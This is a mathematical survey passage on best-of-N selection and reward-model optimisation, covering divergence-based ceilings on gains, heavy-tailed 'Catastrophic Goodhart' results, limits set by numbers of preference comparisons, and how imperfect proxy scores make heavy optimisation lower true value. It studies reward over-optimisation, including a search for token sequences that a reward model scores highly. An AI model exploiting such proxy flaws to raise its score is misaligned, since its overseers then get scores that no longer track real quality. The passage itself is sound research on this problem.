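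Individual long responses usually have tiny probabilities, but short answers may not. If the best answer to a question has a 10% probability under the base policy, best-of-1,000 almost always returns it, so its divergence from the base policy is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats, so the ceiling it puts on the gain is still valid but higher than necessary.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the ceiling for real language models without assuming normally distributed scores. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the base model, scored them with a reward model and reweighted them as tilting would. They treated the reward model's score as the value, and tested a one-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a seven-billion-parameter model on safety. Best-of-N was on or near the estimated ceiling for every N they tried, up to 10,000. Two reinforcement learning algorithms,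 PPO and GRPO, reached only a fraction of it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

Best-of-N's close match to the estimated ceiling is less impressive at the highest divergences. A reweighted average of 10,000 scores cannot exceed the highest score, which best-of-10,000 would return, so the estimated ceiling has to come close to best-of-N there. This does not explain the close match at lower divergences or the shortfall of the reinforcement learning algorithms.

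### How the ceiling depends on the tails

The normal distribution entered the proof only through the average of exp(t(R − μ)). For other distributions, the same argument gives

gain ≤ min over t > 0 of (K + ln E_Q[exp(t(R − μ))]) / t

The exponential gives great weight to rare, very high values. How fast their probability falls therefore determines how the ceiling grows with K.

If all values lie in a range of width w, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple ceiling. It states that the total variation distance between the selector's policy and the base policy is at most √(K/2). This distance is the amount of probability that the selector has to move between responses, and moving it can change the average value by at most w per unit of probability. Therefore

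gain ≤ w√(K/2)

On a scale from 0 to 10, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most one point. The bound has the same square-root form as before, with w/2 in place of σ, but a bounded scale also limits the gain however large the divergence is. For example, if half of all responses pass a test, a selector that always returns a passing response has K = ln 2 and raises the pass rate by 50 percentage points to 100%, so more divergence cannot raise it further.

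With exponential tails, the gain can grow in proportion to K. Suppose the probability of a value above r is exp(−r/s), so the mean and standard deviation are both s. Tilting raises the mean and leaves the distribution exponential. If the gain is g times s, the divergence is g − ln(1 + g), so for large K the gain is a little more than K times s. Best-of-N also gains about (K + 0.58)s for large N. For sub-gamma distributions, a broader class with tails of this kind, Mroueh gives an upper bound of σ√(2K) + cK, where c is a scale for the tail.

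Some distributions have even heavier tails, such as the Pareto distribution in which the probability of a value above r is 1/r³ for r ≥ 1. The next table gives the gain of best-of-N for four distributions, measured in standard deviations of the value under the base policy. The ceilings are the highest possible gains at the same divergence, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.93 nats for N = 1,024.

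| Distribution of values | Best-of-16 | Ceiling | Best-of-1,024 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.92 | 3.25 | 3.44 |
| Exponential | 2.38 | 3.29 | 6.51 | 8.15 |
| Pareto | 2.2 | none | 14.0 | none |

If values follow a Pareto distribution, the average a selector can reach has no ceiling: for any positive limit on divergence and any target average, some policy stays within the limit and reaches the target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for every heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one whose upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

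Their proof raises the probability of extreme values very slightly. Choose a high threshold r and increase the probability of exceeding it to c/r, where c is a constant. The values above the threshold are at least r, so they add at least c to the average. The divergence is roughly

(c/r) ln((c/r) / P(R > r))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, this divergence shrinks towards zero along a suitable sequence of increasing thresholds, because extreme values are not rare enough for the logarithm to outweigh the factor c/r.

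In the Pareto example with c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the selector exceeds the threshold 1% of the time. This raises the average by 15, or about 17 standard deviations, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Under the σ√(2K) formula, the gain at that divergence could be at most 0.02 standard deviations, so a finite standard deviation is not enough for the formula to hold.

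A policy with a small divergence from the base policy can still be very hard to find. The base policy produces a response with a value above a million only once in 10¹⁸ draws, so best-of-N would almost never find one. A selector that trains a model to produce such responses directly might find them with fewer samples.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that for light-tailed distributions, the gain is bounded at any fixed divergence and goes to zero as the divergence does.

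They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. The scores of the smaller model on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did those of the larger one on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. (Strictly speaking, a finite set of possible responses cannot have a heavy-tailed distribution, but its scores can follow one over a wide range.)

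Samples of this size contain little evidence about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, where a heavy tail would matter most. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Returning the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, and the sequence is so improbable under the chat model that the divergence would be over 13 nats. This is some evidence that the scores have light tails, although the search could have missed better sequences. The experiment measured only proxy scores, so it does not settle whether the true values have light tails.

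## How much value can a given number of comparisons support?

The ceiling σ√(2K) keeps rising with the divergence K because it also covers a selector that knows every true value. A selector with a finite number of comparisons has to stop improving somewhere, however far it departs from the base policy. Aouad and colleagues prove a ceiling that depends on both quantities:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2aM)))

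M is the number of comparisons, and a is the admissible share, the probability that an option is a possible answer to the prompt.

### The model

The model starts with a large stock of possible responses to all prompts. Their values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability a, independently of everything else. With a million responses and a = 0.001, a prompt has about 1,000 admissible responses.

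The judge compares the pairs before the prompt arrives. Whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the values or which responses will be admissible. When the prompt arrives, the selector receives all M of the judge's answers and the admissible set, and returns one admissible response, or a fallback worth μ if the set is empty. The base policy is given the list of compared pairs, but not the judge's answers.

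The most important assumption is that the values are independent, because it means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third that nobody has compared. Real reward models are useful because similar responses tend to have similar values. With independent values, old comparisons help with a new prompt only if the same responses are admissible again. Aouad and colleagues therefore describe *a* as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts.

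### Counting the compared options

M comparisons involve at most 2M options. Any other option still has an expected value of μ after the comparisons, so returning it gains nothing on average. The selector therefore does no better than someone who knows the true value of every compared option and returns the best admissible one, or an option of expected value μ if all of those are below μ.

Let L be the lead of that best option over μ, or zero if no compared admissible option is above μ. For any t > 0, exp(tL) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the compared admissible options. There are at most 2aM of these on average, and each contributes exp(t²σ²/2) on average, so

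E[exp(tL)] ≤ 1 + 2aM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2aM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Jensen's inequality says that t E[L] is at most the logarithm of the left side. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ ln(1 + 2aM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the expression that led to σ√(2K), with ln(1 + 2aM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives a ceiling of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2aM)). The divergence ceiling also holds in this model, so the gain is below both ceilings.

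The table uses a = 0.001. The third column gives the divergence at which the comparisons become the tighter limit, and the last column expresses that divergence as the size of a best-of-N search.

| Comparisons | Ceiling from the comparisons | Divergence at the switch, nats | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.26σ | 0.79 | 5 |
| 300,000 | 3.58σ | 6.40 | about 1,600 |
| 600,000 | 3.77σ | 7.09 | about 3,300 |

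Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 0.19σ. Raising it by 1σ would take about 18 million comparisons. The ceiling is also fairly sensitive to a, which nobody can measure directly. At 300,000 comparisons, it is 2.87σ for a = 0.0001 and 4.17σ for a = 0.01.

The proof fails if values are related. Suppose ten measurable features fully determined the value of a response. Enough comparisons would then reveal the value of every response, including those nobody had compared, so the number of compared options would not limit the gain.

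### A construction with the same growth

Aouad and colleagues also show that some selectors come reasonably close. Their construction picks about √(2M) options and compares every pair once, which takes at most M comparisons. If the answers are exact, this gives the full order of those options. When a prompt arrives, the selector considers only the ranked options that are admissible.

When the divergence budget K is at least ln 2, the selector stays within it by drawing a random subset of at most exp(K) of these options and returning the best one. The base policy picks uniformly among the same options, which is equivalent to drawing such a subset and choosing from it at random. Given a subset of size s, returning one particular member has a divergence of ln s from a random choice, and discarding the subset's identity cannot increase this. With K = 2, for example, the subset has seven options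 and the gain is 1.35σ, against a ceiling of 2σ. For budgets below ln 2, the selector draws a pair and returns the better member with probability (1 + √K)/2.

With Bradley-Terry noise, the construction ranks the options by their share of wins. An option with a higher value has a higher expected share, and with m options every actual share is within about √(2 ln m/m) of the expected one. Two options can therefore be ranked in the wrong order only if their values are close. The average loss from these errors goes to zero as m grows, so noise does not change the leading term of the gain.

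The proof's bound on that loss is too loose to be useful at any realistic size. With β = σ and 300,000 comparisons, it allows a loss of about 30,000σ, and it does not fall below σ until M exceeds 10⁷⁰. The construction performs far better than the bound guarantees. With 300,000 comparisons there are about 775 options, and by a rough calculation the share of wins estimates the value of an option 3σ above average to within about 0.15σ. The resulting loss should be only a few hundredths of σ.

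A more serious weakness is that the theorem shows only that a suitable base policy exists. The one in the proof chooses only among options that the judge has already compared, whenever any of them is admissible. A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of responses, nearly all of which the judge has not compared. If the compared responses had a combined probability of one in a million under the base policy, just restricting the choice to them would use 13.8 nats before the selector gained anything from their ranking.

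### Where the factor √2 comes from

As K and a√(2M) both grow, the construction's gain approaches

σ √(2 min(K, ln(a√(2M))))

The ceiling has 2aM inside the logarithm because M comparisons can include up to 2M options. The construction compares every pair, so the same number of comparisons covers only about √(2M) options, and its logarithm contains a√(2M) instead. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so the two gains differ by a factor of √2 when the number of comparisons is the tighter limit.

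The bounds that Aouad and colleagues call tight up to this factor are that tight only when a stays fixed and M is extremely large. The theorem requires a√(2M) to be at least 4, so at a = 0.001 it does not apply below 8 million comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the construction ranks about 775 options, and on average fewer than one of them is admissible. At 8 million, the ratio of the two formulas is still 2.6. The paper's proven guarantee for finite M has a much smaller constant and is at most 0.07σ at 8 million comparisons, while the ceiling is 4.40σ.

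A different fixed plan does better at 300,000 comparisons. The selector can divide about 31,600 options into groups of twenty, compare all pairs within each group, and later return the admissible option that ranks highest in its own group. With exact answers and no limit on divergence, this gains about 1.76σ, roughly half of the 3.58σ ceiling. Comparing 300,000 separate pairs would cover the most options but gain only 0.56σ, the average gain from picking the winner of a single comparison. The ceiling counts an option in full once it has been compared, even if one comparison reveals little about it.

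### The missing noise

The arguments from here on are not in the paper, except where a source is named.

The ceiling does not depend on how accurate the judge is, because in the proof the selector is given the true values of all the compared options. With a = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons decided by coin toss, the ceiling is still 3.58σ, although the selector has learned nothing.

Russo and Zou's inequality, gain ≤ σ√(2 I(J;R)), makes up for this. The choice J cannot carry more information about the values R than the answers do. If each answer supplies at most c nats, then

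gain ≤ σ√(2Mc)

For a judge with a constant error rate, c is the capacity. Russo and Zou also prove that information adds up answer by answer when an analyst chooses each query based on earlier results, so this ceiling applies to adaptive selectors too.

With ten comparisons, e = 0.3 and a = 1, c is 0.082 nats and the noise-sensitive ceiling is 1.28σ, whereas the ceiling from counting options is 2.47σ. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = σ, an answer about a randomly chosen pair supplies about 0.15 nats, which gives a ceiling of 1.75σ. Because Mc grows in proportion to M and the counting ceiling contains only a logarithm, the noise-sensitive ceiling soon becomes the higher of the two and no longer sets the limit. It is the lower one up to M = 57 at e = 0.3 and a = 1, and up to about 1,600 at e = 0.45.

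When a is small, many answers concern two options that turn out to be inadmissible, and the ceiling can be tightened. Suppose the selector learns the true values of all inadmissible options for free. This can only help, and it makes every answer about two inadmissible options worthless. A pair contains at least one admissible option with probability a(2 − a), so

gain ≤ σ√(2a(2 − a)Mc)

For a = 0.001 and M = 600, the gain with a judge with e = 0.3 is then at most 0.44σ, whereas the limit from counting options is 1.26σ. This new ceiling remains the lower of the two limits up to about 23,500 comparisons. With e = 0.45, it still reduces the limit at 300,000 comparisons, from 3.58σ to 2.45σ.

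Noise matters much less when comparisons are plentiful. The knockout tournament with rising leads used about 13 comparisons per option at e = 0.3. With 300,000 comparisons it could handle some 22,000 options, the best of which is about 4σ above average. An exact judge would allow 300,001 options, with the best at 4.6σ. The noisy judge therefore makes the field about thirteen times smaller but reduces the gain by only about an eighth, because the gain depends on the logarithm of the field's size.

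### What adaptive comparisons add

The theorem assumes a fixed list of pairs, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Their ceiling from the comparisons still holds when pairs are chosen adaptively, but one step of the proof needs rechecking. That step treats the values of the compared options as ordinary draws from the normal distribution. An adaptive selector uses earlier answers to choose later pairs, so the compared options could in principle be skewed towards high values.

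Choosing pairs adaptively does not raise the ceiling, provided the selector does not know the admissible set while it is choosing. The selector has no information about an option until that option's first comparison. It picks each new option using only answers about other options, whose values are independent of the new one's, so the new option is still an ordinary draw when it is picked. The average of exp(t(R − μ)) over these new options is therefore still exp(t²σ²/2), and there are still at most 2M of them. An option that is never compared still has expected value μ.

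With exact answers and a = 1, an adaptive selector can nearly reach this limit. M comparisons are enough to find the best of M + 1 options, either by a knockout or by sequential selection, which compares the current champion with each remaining option in turn. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) finds that sequential selection uses fewer comparisons than a complete tournament, which compares all pairs, but has a weaker guarantee when the comparisons are unreliable.

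The next table compares the two approaches for exact answers, a = 1 and no limit on divergence.

| Comparisons | All pairs, fixed in advance | Knockout | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.8σ | 2.6σ | 3.3σ |
| 300,000 | 3.2σ | 4.6σ | 5.2σ |
| 10¹² | 4.9σ | 7.1σ | 7.5σ |

The knockout gains about √2 times as much in every row. This suggests that with exact answers, the gap between the paper's two bounds is the value of adaptivity. Confirming this requires showing that no other fixed plan does much better than comparing all pairs.

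A pair fixed in advance has probability q² of having both members in the top fraction q of the value distribution, so a plan of M comparisons contains Mq² such pairs on average. If q is 0.1/√M, the average is 0.01, so there is almost never such a pair. Without one, an option in the top group would have won the same comparisons wherever it stood in that group, so the answers cannot show whether it is near the group's top or bottom. A fixed plan therefore cannot reliably find options much rarer than one in √M, and for large M its gain cannot go much beyond σ√(2 ln √M). *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons* (Braverman, Mao and Weinberg, 2016) applies the same observation to the related task of dividing n options into a top k and the rest. With dn comparisons in a single round, any method misplaces on the order of n/d options, because too few options near the boundary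 are compared with an option that lies between them and the boundary.

Adding a second round recovers much of the loss. According to *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, finding the best of n options takes on the order of n^(4/3) comparisons in two rounds and, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of n in three. M comparisons can therefore cover about √M options in one round, M^(3/4) in two and nearly M in three. For very large M, the corresponding gains are 71%, 87% and nearly 100% of the ceiling.

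Bradley-Terry noise removes the limit on fixed plans. Suppose two options are 2σ and 3σ above the same opponent. An exact judge prefers both to the opponent every time, so repeating the comparisons never reveals which of the two is better. With β = σ, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the first 88% of the time and the second 95% of the time, so repetition does separate them. A fixed plan can use this by comparing many options with the same small reference group.

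The error in the scores then shrinks like one over the square root of the group's size. The other factors in the paper's loss calculation grow more slowly than any power of M, so a reference group of M^0.01 options is eventually large enough and leaves room for about M^0.99 options to choose from. If the group grows still more slowly, a fixed plan gets as close to the ceiling as one likes for large enough M. This applies to astronomically large datasets. With 300,000 comparisons and β = σ, a rough calculation suggests that a reference group would improve on comparing all pairs by less than 0.1σ.

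(Adaptive selectors cope with this noise as well, as the knockout by Falahatgar and colleagues shows.)

If the comparisons come before the prompt, the top option will be admissible only with probability a, so the selector needs to rank the best few thousand options to make it likely that at least one is admissible. With M = 300,000, a = 0.001 and exact answers, it could compare about 220,000 options with one good benchmark and then sort the 6,000 or so that beat it. Returning the best admissible option gains about 2.8σ, which is well above the 1.76σ from fixed groups of twenty but below the 3.58σ ceiling.

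Waiting for the prompt adds even more value, because the admissible set is then known and every comparison can be between admissible options (a = 1). If there are enough admissible options, a knockout with 300,000 comparisons gains 4.6σ.

Some experimental evidence suggests that adaptive collection helps language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on preferences from a simulated judge, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge's choices were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. In the offline version, all the compared responses came from the original language model. In the adaptive versions, the researchers updated the language model and its reward model after every 64 comparisons and drew the next responses from the updated language model. The most efficient version also tracked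 how uncertain its reward model was and used this to choose which responses to compare.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version matched the offline version with 200,000, measured by how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. Asghari and colleagues project that a million adaptive comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. Their algorithm also changes the training rule to stop performance from collapsing, so choosing better pairs may not explain the whole reduction in comparisons.

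The result agrees with the theory only in direction. In the model with exact answers and a = 1, a fixed plan needs about M²/2 comparisons to match a knockout with M, so 20,000 adaptive comparisons would match 200 million fixed ones. The mechanism also differs, because each training prompt in the experiment was unique and received a single comparison, so there was no knockout among answers to one prompt. The adaptive versions improved because comparisons on one prompt gave the models information about the next, which the theory rules out by assuming independent values.

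### More divergence and a plateau

Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows like ln(aM). They write that a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimising against the proxy. The claim about smaller budgets follows from the theorem, at least when the base policy is as favourable as the one in their construction. The warning about larger budgets does not follow, because the proxy in their proof never makes extra divergence harmful.

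That proxy is the posterior mean, the expected value of each option given all the comparisons. For any policy that relies only on the comparisons and the admissible set,

average true value of the returned option = average proxy score of the returned option

A selector with a larger budget can still use every policy that a smaller budget permits, so its best achievable average proxy score cannot fall as the budget K rises. The average true value equals the average proxy score, so it cannot fall either. The gain stops rising once the selector always returns the admissible option with the highest posterior mean.

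*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes the same point about business decisions. Someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value tends to be disappointed, because a high estimate is often partly luck. Smith and Winkler recommend modeling the estimates with standard Bayesian methods, which can correct for this and may also change which alternative ranks first.

With a cruder proxy, stronger optimisation can lower expected value. Suppose the proxy is the raw share of wins, the answers are exact and the opponents are random. One draft has won 14 of its 15 comparisons, or 93%, and its posterior mean is 1.28σ above average. Another has won its only comparison, so its share is 100%, but its posterior mean is only 0.56σ above average. Choosing the second draft over the first raises the proxy score but lowers expected value by 0.72σ.

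The gain can therefore decline only if the proxy differs from the posterior mean, and in practice every proxy does. Computing the posterior mean requires the correct distribution of values and the correct model of the judge's errors, including any bias. A reward model fitted to maximise the likelihood of the annotators' choices is not guaranteed to avoid a decline. The ceiling σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2aM))) still applies to it, but under a flat ceiling the gain can either level off or fall, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

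## What is lost when candidates are ranked by an imperfect proxy?

Whether error in the proxy only shrinks the gain of best-of-N or eventually cancels it depends on how valuable the highest-scoring responses really are.

### When error only shrinks the gain

Suppose the proxy score and the true value of a base-policy response are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A response whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected true value ρσz above average. Best-of-N therefore has

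gain = ρσ m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. At N = 16, a proxy with ρ = 0.7, which puts 75% of random pairs in the right order, gains 1.24σ instead of 1.77σ.

If the score is the true value plus an independent normal error, then at ρ = 0.7 the errors are about as widely spread as the true values. The top-scoring of sixteen candidates then scores 2.52σ above average, and about half of that lead is error. The share of error, 1 − ρ², is the same for any number of candidates, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Ranking by this proxy is therefore the same as ranking by the posterior mean given the score, and adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the one selected.

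An imperfect proxy requires many more candidates to achieve the same gain as a perfect one. At ρ = 0.7, selecting the top-ranked of 1,024 candidates gains 2.27σ, which a perfect proxy would achieve with about 53.

### When the highest scores are mostly error

Now suppose a proxy scores almost every response perfectly, but one response in 1,000 contains some feature that fools it. The proxy scores these responses above all others, although their true value is only average. If any of them is among the N candidates, best-of-N returns one and gains nothing on average. Otherwise it gains the full m(N)σ, so

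gain = 0.999^N m(N) σ

| Candidates | Gain, normal errors, ρ = 0.7 | Gain, proxy fooled by 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.24σ | 1.74σ |
| 130 | 1.82σ | 2.28σ |
| 1,000 | 2.27σ | 1.19σ |
| 5,000 | 2.57σ | 0.02σ |

The fooled proxy works best with about 130 candidates and is almost useless with 5,000. Yet it orders 99.9% of random pairs correctly, while the proxy with normal errors gets a quarter of them wrong. Accuracy on random pairs therefore poorly predicts whether a proxy will still work when there are many candidates.

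### True value at each score quantile

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe both cases with one curve. Let v(u) be the average true value of responses at score quantile u. Best-of-N returns a response whose quantile has density N u^(N−1), so

average true value returned = ∫ v(u) N u^(N−1) du

The proxy affects the result only through v. Doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that keeps their order, does not affect the result. With normal errors, v rises all the way to the top. For the fooled proxy, it rises until u = 0.999 and then drops to the average.

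Going from N to N + 1 candidates changes the average true value by

∫ u^N (1 − u) dv(u)

An extra candidate changes the selection only if it outscores the current best. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the first N candidates all lie below quantile u and the new one lies above it. When that happens, the selection moves from below u to above it, and the result includes any rise or fall in the curve at u. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding the thousandth candidate depends mainly on how the curve changes around the 99.9th percentile.

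Gui and colleagues use this formula to work out when more candidates can do harm:

- If v never falls, the average true value never falls as N grows.
- If v rises to a single peak and then falls, best-of-N also has a single peak, at a finite N.
- In general, the average true value has no more turning points than v. Averaging can smooth out a turn in the curve, but it can't create one.

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for any bounded true value v, the average either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. This holds if v turns at most once, but it can fail if v turns more often. Suppose answers are right if their score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a right answer 61% of the time at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000.

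A flaw in the highest scores has little effect at small N. If two proxies have the same curve except in the top fraction q of scores, their averages under best-of-N differ by at most 1 − (1 − q)^N times the range of true values. For q = 0.001 and N = 32, this is 3.2% of the range. A test with 32 candidates would therefore barely detect a flaw that removes nearly two-thirds of the gain at N = 1,000.

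### Which errors cause a downturn

Gui and colleagues also consider proxies whose score is a bounded true value plus an independent error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A response can reach a very high score through a large error alone, or through a high true value and a slightly smaller error. With normal errors, the smaller error is far more probable, and increasingly so at higher scores, so the highest scores go to the most valuable responses. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the smaller error is more probable only by a fixed factor, so the expected true value v levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, that factor shrinks towards one as the score rises. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of value, and v returns to the average.

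The next table shows this for a set of answers, half of them right (value 1) and half wrong (value 0). It gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right.

| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% |

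With heavy-tailed errors, if best-of-N ever beats a random draw, its performance must eventually decline as N grows, though the decline may start only at a large N. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found clear downturns for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations between proxy and true value that they tried. A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the gain was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

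Even normally distributed errors can do harm if their size depends on the true value. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy scores the right answer higher in 67% of pairs that contain one of each, and best-of-2 returns a right answer 59% of the time. But wrong answers get the highest scores because their scores vary more. At N = 64, best-of-N returns a right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 50% for a random draw. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the true value of the returned answer approaches the value at which the errors are most spread out. If that value is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random.

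### Bounds based on the squared error

Measuring v requires the true values of the highest-scoring responses, which developers rarely have. A worst-case bound needs less information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the proxy by its mean squared error under the base policy, τ². They compare the selector with a comparator policy, which is any policy whose expected true value the selector is meant to match. The shortfall is the comparator's expected true value minus the selector's.

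Their bounds also depend on how far the comparator is from the base policy. Let the ratio of a response be its probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the base policy. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio over the comparator's responses. A comparator that picks at random from the best 1% of responses has a ratio of 100 for each of them, so C = 100. (A larger C means worse coverage.)

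By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the proxy's error on the comparator's responses is at most τ√C. No selector can avoid an error of this order in general. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selector and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a case with

shortfall ≥ τ√C / 4

This holds however many candidates the selector draws, because all the error may be confined to a group of responses with total probability 1/C. Errors of size τ√C in that group give a mean squared error of τ², and the selector cannot tell from the scores which responses are in the group. With τ = 0.001 on a value scale from 0 to 1 and C = 100, the errors could be 0.01 on one response in a hundred, and the minimum shortfall is 0.0025.

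For best-of-N, the ratio to the base policy is at most N, so the same inequality limits the average error on its choices to τ√N. Huang and colleagues combine this with the risk of not drawing a good enough candidate. On a scale from 0 to 1, and up to a constant factor, they get

shortfall ≤ (C/N) ln(1/τ) + τ√N

for N somewhat larger than C. More candidates reduce the first term and increase the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best N is (C/τ)^(2/3) and the shortfall is (Cτ²)^(1/3). For C = 100 and τ = 0.001, that means about 2,150 candidates and a shortfall of 0.046, whereas τ√C is only 0.01.

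### Why best-of-N can fall short of the optimum

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which determines both how many responses it searches and how strongly it trusts the proxy.

A comparator might follow the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise return a response from an excellent group that the base policy produces once in 10,000 draws. Its coverage coefficient is about 2, so proxy errors change its average score by at most 1.4τ. Best-of-N needs about 100 candidates to find a member of the group 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases it still picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, and proxy errors can lower its average score by up to 10τ.

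Huang and colleagues prove that a tighter analysis cannot remove this weakness. For every N, there is a case with a modest coverage coefficient in which best-of-N falls short by at least the order of τ^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. A better selector would fall short by only the order of τ.

Best-of-N does much better against a comparator that never raises the probability of any response far above its probability under the base policy. If the ratio of the two probabilities is at most C for every response, the risk of missing a good candidate falls like exp(−N/C) rather than C/N. About C ln(1/τ) candidates are then enough, and the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a logarithm. The comparator that picks at random from the best 1% meets this condition. The hard cases are comparators that give a few very rare responses much more probability than the base policy does.

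### Regularising with χ² divergence

Huang and colleagues propose a selector that separates the two jobs of N. It aims for the policy that maximises

average proxy score − b × χ² divergence from the base policy

where b sets the strength of the penalty and the χ² divergence is (C − 1)/2, with C now the selector's own coverage coefficient. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a weight,

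max(0, (score − c)/b)

The cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to one. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and b = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. The selector then ignores the lowest-scoring four-fifths of responses, and the weight rises in a straight line from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at a score of 1.

To sample from this policy, the selector

- draws N responses and finds the cutoff at which their average weight is one;
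- draws N fresh responses and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight;
- returns the first one it accepts, or one further random draw if it accepts none.

With b close to τ/√C and enough candidates, the shortfall is of order τ√C, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Drawing more candidates makes the sampling more accurate, so the guarantee never gets worse. The number of candidates required is of order √C/τ, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10,000 in the example above, compared with 2,150 for best-of-N. Choosing the best b also requires knowing C and τ, which a developer will usually have to guess.

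A penalty on KL divergence does not give the same protection. It produces a policy that is exponentially tilted by the proxy score, and Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this policy can fail to meet the guarantee no matter how strong the penalty is.

### Bounds based on wrongly ordered pairs

Multiplying every proxy score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N chooses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore measure the proxy by its disagreement rate η, the probability that the proxy and the true value order two random base-policy responses differently. A tie under only one of the two measures counts as half a disagreement. They also judge the selector by its win rate against a fresh draw, so the shortfall becomes a difference in win rates.

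Let P(y) be the comparator's probability of response y and Q(y) the base policy's. The coverage term is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds L times the base policy's:

E(L) = Σ max(P(y) − L Q(y), 0)

For the comparator that picks from the best 1%, E(50) is 0.5 and E(100) is zero. Up to a constant factor and a logarithm of 1/η, Sriraman and Block prove that

shortfall ≤ Nη + E(N/ln(1/η))

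The proof uses a capped comparator, the policy closest to the original one that gives no response more than L times its base probability. It has three parts:

1. Replace the comparator with its capped version, and judge it by the proxy instead of the true value. The cap costs at most E(L) in win rate. No response is more than L times as common as under the base policy, so changing the judge costs at most Lη.
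2. Compare the capped comparator with best-of-N, still judged by the proxy. A selector could imitate the capped comparator by rejection sampling from N candidates, which costs at most ½ exp(−N/L) in win rate. Best-of-N does at least as well as this imitation, because it picks the highest proxy score from the same candidates.
3. Judge best-of-N by the true value again. Its ratio to the base policy is at most N, so this costs at most Nη.

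Adding up the costs gives a bound without hidden constants:

shortfall ≤ (N + L)η + E(L) + ½ exp(−N/L)

Suppose the disagreement rate η is 0.001 and the comparator picks at random from the best 10% of responses, so that E(10) = 0. With N = 40 and L = 10, the shortfall is at most 0.059. The comparator wins 95% of the time, so best-of-40 must win at least 89% of the time. The proxy fooled by one response in 1,000 has this disagreement rate, and it wins 96% of the time at N = 40.

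The bound is much less useful for the proxy with normal errors and ρ = 0.7. This proxy disagrees with the true value on 25% of pairs, so from N = 4 onwards the bound doesn't rule out any loss, however large, even though the win rate keeps rising. The bound is this loose because it covers the worst case, in which all the disagreements are among the highest scores.

Sriraman and Block also show that no selector can do much better in the worst case. Their lower bound is of order Lη + E(L), minimized over L, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithm. The proof starts with a proxy and raises the true values of a small group of responses with total probability η. Few random pairs include a member of this group, so the disagreement rate stays at or below η. The selector has no information about which responses are in the group, and for any selector there is some such group from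 which it returns a response with probability at most 2η. A comparator chosen with knowledge of the group can return its members much more often.

### Why win rate and expected value disagree

Huang and colleagues find best-of-N suboptimal for expected value, while Sriraman and Block find it nearly optimal for win rate. Both results are correct, because a rare and very valuable response can account for most of the expected value while hardly affecting the win rate.

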